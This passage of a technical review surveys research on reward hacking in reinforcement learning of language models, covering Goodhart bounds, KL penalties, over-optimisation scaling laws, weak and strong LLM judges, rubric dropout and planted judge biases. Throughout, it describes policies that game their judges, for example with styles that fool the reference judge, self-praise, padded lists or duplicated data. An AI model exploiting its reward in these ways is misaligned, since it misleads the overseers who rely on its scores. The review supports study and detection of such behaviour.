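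Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Suppose the starting policy produces an output with an error above 10,000 once in a trillion times, and a new policy does so once in a thousand times but otherwise behaves the same. The average proxy reward would rise by about 10, while the KL divergence from the starting policy would be only about 0.02. The true reward would barely change, because 99.9% of the outputs are the same as before. If the error has a heavy enough tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily low KL divergence and no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

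This problem cannot happen with a score between 0 and 1, because changing one output in a thousand can raise the average by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward as a way to prevent it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so no output in a group of eight can have an advantage above about 2.6, however large its reward. Their result could matter more for forecasts of quantities without an upper limit, such as the speed-up from a code change.

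With bounded rewards, a small KL divergence also limits the damage. Pinsker's inequality implies that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL ÷ 2). At a KL divergence of 0.02, the average benchmark result can therefore change by at most 10 points out of 100. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 1, which is the whole range, so the inequality gives no protection. A script of 2,000 tokens reaches this divergence with an average of only 0.001 per token.

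Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. A benchmark score has an upper limit, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The independence assumption is a more serious problem, because judges reject correct answers to hard problems far more often than correct answers to easy ones. The error in a recipe's score therefore depends on what makes the recipe useful.

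If the error depends on true quality, it can mislead even when it averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, more than 99% of the outputs that score above 4 are middling ones whose scores the noise has inflated. Raising the cutoff further leaves almost nothing but these middling outputs, so harder selection doesn't pick out the excellent ones.

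They tested two reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, although they could not search every possible text. Other work has still measured a fall in true reward under heavy optimisation, and they suspect the cause is dependence between error and quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is useless (the weak Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong one). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent.

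### A correlation that breaks down during training

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's outputs. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy. This threshold is more practical than that of Skalse and colleagues. In the example with checking and variety, the true reward fell from its peak but ended above its starting value, so this would not count as hacking.

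In one of their experiments, a few self-driving cars influence traffic on a motorway. The true reward depends on everyone's travel time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under normal driving, but the trained policy made its cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars queuing on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to about −57,000.

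A proxy is hackable by this definition if any policy with the highest possible proxy reward does worse than the starting policy. DataChef's judge is almost certainly hackable. A script that makes 100 copies of one correct question earns the maximum reward of 1.0, but its data would probably train a worse model than the average recipe from the starting policy. GRPO may not find such a script, however.

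Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy, and r is the correlation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It is the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. The formula doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors, and it holds no matter how the proxy fails on rare outputs.

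Choosing the best of N candidates changes the distribution of outputs by a known amount, χ² = N² ÷ (2N − 1) − 1, so the formula also applies to the selection example. The next table uses r = 0.59 and assumes normally distributed scores.

| Candidates | Proxy gain | True gain if jointly normal | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
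| 32 | 2.07 | 1.22 | −1.84 |

Selecting from four candidates is certain to give some improvement, whatever the relationship looks like beyond its correlation. With 32 candidates, the correlation alone cannot rule out a loss of up to 1.84 standard deviations. Whether selection then helps or harms depends on how the proxy behaves for unusual outputs, which can't be determined from the correlation.

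The formula suggests penalising the square root of χ² instead of the KL divergence, with a weight of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. At r = 0.59, the weight is 0.81 standard deviations, and it shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1. The square root of χ² grows faster than the KL divergence when training favours outputs that were rarer at the start. If a kind of script that the starting policy wrote 1% of the time makes up half the output after training, the KL divergence is 1.6 and χ² is 24. If the starting policy wrote it only 0.01% of the time, the KL divergence is 3.9 and χ² is about 2,500. Making the script a hundred times rarer at the start therefore multiplies the KL penalty by about 2.4 and the √χ² penalty by about 10.

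Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and χ² penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, a KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. Using a penalty clearly helped, but the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between repeated KL runs. The penalised scores are also for whichever weight gave each method the highest true reward. With data recipes, finding that weight would require fine-tuning models for every weight tried.

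Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, not only in the actions it chooses, because small changes in action can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lower insulin doses eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. Their paper shows that the two penalties are equivalent for a policy that writes a complete response in one go, as DataChef's does. The penalties would differ for an agent that builds a dataset over many steps.

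For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but the formula cannot guarantee a gain. In such a case, the penalty prevents hacking but may also prevent progress. A gain is even harder to guarantee when the judge's score has a maximum. If a perfect score is 1.5 standard deviations above the starting average, the formula can guarantee an improvement only while χ² is below about 3.5, roughly the change produced by choosing the best of eight responses.

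Later work builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) combines it with robust optimisation, a family of methods that plan for the worst case. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy, and proves that the repaired proxy is not hackable under that definition. For data recipes, useful feedback would probably have to include some real training runs.

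Applying the formula to DataChef requires the correlation among recipes that the policy wrote at the start of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues measured it among existing datasets, which may vary more because the starting policy had already learned from example recipes filtered for working code and good data. If the policy's recipes varied only half as much in score as the existing datasets, and the relationship was otherwise the same, a correlation of 0.59 would shrink to 0.34. The largest guaranteed gain would then fall from 0.19, with four candidates, to about 0.06, with two.

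Measuring the right correlation is feasible because it would take 50 runs, each fine-tuning a model on one of 50 recipes from the starting policy. Rewarding every candidate with its true result would take 40,000 runs. If the correlation came out at 0.59 again, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.37 to 0.75.

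## Training against one judge and measuring with a stronger one

Because checking a policy against the true reward throughout training is so expensive, many studies let a second, stronger judge stand in for it. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. The stronger model, the reference judge, labels a large set of outputs.
2. Researchers train a weaker judge to reproduce those labels.
3. They train a policy with only the weaker judge's scores as the reward.
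4. At regular intervals, both judges score the policy's answers to the same held-out prompts.

Scoring the policy with both judges during training gives two curves, which usually rise together at first. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy is over-optimising. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its reference judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, only for evaluation, so that its verdicts stay independent of the training reward.

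### The original experiment

Leo Gao, who had earlier seen performance rise and then fall with a text filter, ran the first large experiment of this kind with John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures how far one can optimise against a model of human preferences. This takes far more labels than people could affordably provide, so the team replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to produce 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them.

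The team then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways: best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, and reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. In both cases the reference score rose, peaked and fell, and a short formula fitted each curve:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the reference score, measured in standard deviations above the starting policy's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient α describes the early gain in the score, and β describes the effect that later lowers it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, so d can be calculated from n, the number of responses.

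The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β), where the reference score is α² / (4β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 with a score of 1.0.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | d | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

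Choosing from 60,000 responses is then hardly better than choosing from four, although the proxy score of the chosen response is much higher.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the reference score is βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 7.4, which is a KL divergence of 55, and the score there is 1.48. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method therefore can't be used for the other. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the reference score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

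Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 400 and raises the peak reference score from 1.48 to 3.01. A slightly more robust judge can therefore lead to a much higher reference score, but only if training continues long enough to reach the later peak.

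More labels also helped, although the coefficients followed no clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not help, but a single pass over four times as many clearly did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than the smaller one because it started out better, but its reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

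The team found the formulas by trying several forms to describe the data. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the starting point, because its slope is infinite there. However, the best-of-n formula, which the team chose using data for up to 1,000 responses, correctly predicted the curve for up to 60,000.

### What later studies added

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, also get worse at high KL divergence. It adds that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had predicted something similar from their formula. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds and retraining the proxy before each should raise the final score by βd ln k, so going from one round to two helps as much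 as going from two to four. Their calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the missing rule for the amount of data. In a simplified model where the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, they prove that

true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

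K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ the standard deviation of quality, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum by only 37%. The formula also suggests that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a larger divergence adds risk without raising the maximum gain.

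They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak reference score rose roughly with √(ln M), as predicted, even when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, so it remains open whether the rule holds in reinforcement learning.

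Other papers question a judge's overall accuracy and the policy's average score, the two numbers that such studies usually report. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows mathematically that errors among the best responses cause most of the harm. A proxy that misranks these responses can appear to work while the policy is still close to its starting point, but the policy's win rate collapses as it moves away. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the whole distribution of scores from the two judges, because averages can hide disagreement about the best responses.

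### Judges that agree on fixed data and diverge in training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the design with LLM judges and GRPO in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which DataChef also uses as its judge. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores.

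Liu and colleagues compared non-reasoning judges, which output a score immediately, with reasoning judges, which write out their thinking first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, which mainly taught them to keep to the format. The team used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. A run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, 32 of which ran only the judge.

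With either kind of judge, most policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. But every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking, and its reference score rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges improved slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, when their reference scores rose sharply.

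Tests on fixed data showed almost no sign of this. The next table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 held-out responses, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
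| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high by the end |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high by the end |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement on fixed data led to reward hacking, while training against the one with the lowest produced policies that the reference judge rated very highly. Agreement on fixed data would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a judge.

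One possible reason is that the fixed responses came from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured on such responses can be misleading, because during training a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs. Another possible reason is that overall agreement includes differences between easy and hard prompts, which GRPO ignores.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured how large this effect can be. GPT-5-mini's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of a GPT-5.2 reference judge across all prompts, but at only 0.54 within a prompt. Under a normal approximation, the lower correlation reduces the chance of picking the better of two responses from 82% to 68%. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in DataChef by calculating the correlation separately for each task.

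### A high reference score can also be a mistake

The high scores overstated the success of the reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of their highest-scoring policy and found that it had learned a systematic way of writing responses that the reference judge wrongly rated as excellent, instead of learning to answer requests well. The policy did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. The judge's prompt already contained a warning about responses written to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen the prompt did not help.

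The same outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, the policy, a small Llama model, scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A related policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The researchers discovered the problem only by reading the outputs, since neither the reference curve nor the benchmark revealed it.

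A falling score from the reference judge is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising score is weaker evidence that the policy has improved, because both judges may be making the same mistake. Shared mistakes seem especially likely when the training judge has learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, since a policy that learns to mislead the training judge may also mislead the reference judge.

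This finding is also relevant to DataChef, whose reward comes directly from gpt-oss-120b. Its policy controls what the judge reads only through a script, although the script can have an LLM rewrite the items in any style. DataChef trained on only about 40,000 recipes in total, whereas the sudden rise in Liu and colleagues' experiments came after at least 700,000 responses. Seeing no sign of the problem in a short run gives little reassurance about a long one.

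A KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking either. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights with their 14B non-reasoning judge, and the reference score fell every time the policy learned to score well with that judge. In the OpenAI experiments, a penalty only had the effect of stopping early. The policy stopped at a lower KL divergence, but its reference score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues got a small gain with a penalty where training without one caused a large loss. That result is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping if the unpenalised run had gone far past its peak.

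### A different reference judge, a different winner

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared the same two kinds of judge on creative writing and got the opposite result. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned to predict which of two stories received more Reddit votes, and it matched the votes 79% of the time. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its labels, then used those judges to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, a version of DPO that keeps collecting new pairs from the current policy.

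On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the judges that answered directly, at every size. But in training, the judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. After the peak, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the others.

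Even within one kind of judge, higher accuracy did not always help. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its own training. Training against the version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against the final version, which had 82.3% accuracy.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without showing them any of the reference judge's reasoning. The judges Liu and colleagues trained this way also led to reward hacking. In addition, policy training in the creative writing study stopped after about 460 steps, well before the reference scores began to rise sharply in the other study.

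Similarity to the reference judge may also explain these results, since the winning judges in both studies were the ones that worked most like it. Liu and colleagues' reference judge reasons before it scores, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning. The Reddit-trained reference answers directly, and so did the judges that did best by its standard. Raychev and colleagues themselves note that judges that work like the reference might look better without producing better stories.

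In a limited check, a different model, Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). That policy had a clear advantage under one reference judge but almost none under Qwen3-235B, though 80 comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate real difference.

The studies agree that larger judges work better. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the strongest direct judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters. Larger judges also did better in the OpenAI experiments, and they delayed the decline in those of Liu and colleagues.

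### Rubrics, and a way to slow the decline

Many people train against a weak judge because a strong one would be too expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this with two commercial models. GPT-4o mini scored every response during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per input token, scored only answers to a separate set of test questions, once every 20 training steps.

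The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions, using rubrics to compute the reward. Each training prompt had a rubric of weighted criteria, typically just under 30 of them. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

For the 8B model on medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The reference score then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

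If either judge were too generous or too strict by a constant amount, its whole curve would shift up or down. That could create a gap between the curves, but it couldn't make one fall while the other rises. For example, if the reference judge marked every answer 10 points too high, its medical curve would peak at 41.2% instead of 31.2%, but still at step 240 and with the same fall afterwards.

Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't apply to a bias that changes as the policy's writing changes. Liu and colleagues' reference judge had such a bias, which made a curve rise when it should not have. The outputs in the rubric experiments suggest that the decline was real. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit.

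The proposed remedy leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. The same shortened list applies to all 16 responses to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The training judge scores the full list regardless, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

Suppose response A beats its group on only one criterion, with a weight of 4, and response B beats it on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. With the full list of criteria, both lead by 4. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 2 on average, but A's lead is either 4 or 0, while B's is usually between 1 and 3. The standard deviation is 2 for A and 1 for B. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

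The next table shows the reference scores in percent. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Questions | Peak without dropout | Late average without dropout | With 30% dropout | With 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
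| 1.7B | Medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the 8B policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without. In all six rows, the peak without dropout is higher than either late average with dropout. Anyone who can run the reference judge every 20 steps would do better to stop at the peak. Dropout is more useful to people who have no reference judge and can't tell when the peak has passed.

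Most of these figures come from a single training run each. The team repeated only one run, the 4B policy on medical questions with 50% dropout, and the late average was 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second. The second result is no better than training without dropout, and the difference between the two runs is larger than any other medical gain in the table. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8B policy on science questions are harder to attribute to chance.

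A variant called block dropout removes criteria with similar wording together. If two criteria measure the same thing, 50% dropout removes both a quarter of the time when it treats them separately, but half the time when it treats them as one. Block dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings. The largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs and disappears against the stronger one.

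### From single responses to datasets

A reference judge is a proxy too, even when nobody has optimised against it. The OpenAI paper lists the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The reference model gave 0.48 to the best of 10, "A sponge", and 0.55 to the best of 30,000, a sentence about a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. Averaging over many questions removes most of this noise, but not a bias that affects the reference model's scores on every question.

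All the experiments in this section also score responses one at a time or in pairs. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, a policy was trained with a direct judge, and 94% of the stories from its best checkpoint opened with the same line. The reference judge could not penalise this repetition because it was given at most two stories at a time. Someone who reads a single story might not mind the opening, but a model trained on thousands of these stories would learn very little about how to begin one.

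Data recipes make this limitation more serious. A researcher could repeat the DataChef training and have a stronger model relabel the 100 sampled items from each recipe. If the policy had begun to produce wrong answers that gpt-oss-120b accepts, the stronger model's average might well fall and reveal it. But 100 copies of one correct item would earn a perfect score from both judges, so both averages would rise while the models trained on the data got worse.

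## Whether the judge or the criteria are at fault

The 100 copies get through because DataChef has no check for them, and catching them would require adding one. DataChef does check for correctness, so when a wrong answer passes, the judge has misapplied that check. A better judge would catch more of these wrong answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two faults separately. They used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was:

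reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

If an answer meets a criterion with weight 5, misses one with weight 3 and avoids a fault with weight 2, its reward is (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. The rubrics in these experiments had only desirable criteria.

In each subject, one run used GPT-4o mini as the judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, which is also DataChef's judge. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel used the same rubrics, so any gap between its scores and the reward comes from the training judge. The three models also compared answers without a rubric, to test the criteria themselves.

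### How often the judges were wrong

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the panel's majority vote on answers to 1,000 questions per subject. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
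| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The usual false-positive rate covers only the criteria that an answer fails to meet, so it is higher than these figures. If answers really meet about 30% of the criteria, which is close to the panel's scores for the untrained policy, GPT-4o mini accepts about 15% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science, while gpt-oss-120b accepts 7–8%. Youden's J would be about 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and 0.8 for gpt-oss-120b.

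The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with about 3,200 from human experts in each subject, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored 79 to 81, gpt-oss-120b scored 80, and GPT-4o mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as closely as the panel members did, some of its apparent errors may be the panel's.

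### What the policy learns from the errors

The exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's latest progress is undeserved. It is the share, by weight, of criteria newly credited by the training judge in the last 25 steps that all three panel members reject. In this invented example, the rate is (3 + 1) ÷ 10 = 40%.

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel members who accept it | Counts as wrong |
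|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a blood test | 4 | 3 | No |
| Explains why the test is needed | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Names two warning signs | 2 | 1 | No |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 1 | 0 | Yes |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In medicine with GPT-4o mini, the rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

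This rate can rise even if the judge isn't making more mistakes. Suppose the policy really improves on 60 criteria in one interval and the judge wrongly credits 40 others, for a rate of 40%. If real progress then slows to 20 criteria while the judge wrongly credits another 40, the rate is 67%. Either way, most of the new credit GPT-4o mini gives the policy late in training is undeserved.

Scores on HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians, show how this affected the answers. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text reports a quarter. With gpt-oss-120b, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The weaker judge therefore lowered the final score by about 4 points, but the policy still ended well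 above where it started. Each configuration had only one training run.

### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for two things, and the answer contains one.
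- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim or a reason that the answer never gives.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer mentions a related idea or the right topic, but not the specific point.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions. All three favour an answer that touches on many points without developing them. In the rubric dropout experiments, Yang, Guo and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini's errors were almost all criteria it wrongly accepted as met. It wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria.

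*MetaRubric* (2026) tests whether a judge is giving credit for content the response never states. It deletes the passage that supposedly earned the credit and asks the judge to grade the response again. Sometimes the judge still gives the credit. Removing such a credit can turn the response's GRPO advantage from positive to negative.

DataChef's correctness check is vulnerable to the first kind of error. A judge that checks only the final part of a multi-part answer would pass items with mistakes in the earlier parts.

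### Planting a bias in the judge

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward bonus for one of four features: particular words, a fixed format, a tone of blessing or reassurance, or praise of the answer itself. They tested each feature on two datasets, one on following instructions and one on health. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. In the other two, it apparently produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

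The exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. To explain the difference, the researchers calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.32 ÷ 0.68) = 0.53.

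| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

In both datasets, the policy exploited a feature sooner if the feature tended to occur in good answers, presumably because training was already making those answers more likely. There were only six runs, but the policy exploited the features in the same order when the team changed the size of the bonus.

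The damage depended on which feature the bonus rewarded. Training on health questions raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but only to 43.2 with the bonus for tone. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, some of the same policies showed little or no loss.

The fixed format spread most slowly through the policy's outputs, and the untrained model could produce it only 66% of the time when asked. A data recipe has no such limit, because one line in a script can add a favoured phrase to every item.

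Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an LLM agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs. The agent can compare early and late answers and run its own statistics, but it has no access to the unbiased score. It detected all six cases and identified when they began to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that read a fixed sample of answers missed three of the six. For data recipes, an agent could search the scripts for lines that became common just as the reward rose.

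### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose another check that needs no second judge, called the self-internalization gap. It measures how differently the policy writes with and without the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these answers with the rubric in the prompt.
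3. Calculate the same average for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write answers that satisfy the rubric without seeing it. The comparison makes sense because the policy does very well with the rubric in its prompt. In medicine, the panel gave those answers an average score of about 0.81, compared with at most 0.38 for ordinary answers.

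Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini, both peaked at step 250, while the training reward kept rising until the end. Stopping at the peak would have left the panel's score about 2 points higher out of 100.

The gap can show that a policy has stopped getting closer to the rubric, but not that the rubric is a poor target. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, but judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained policy.

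### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original policy with the final one from the medical run with gpt-oss-120b. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy | Change |
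|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

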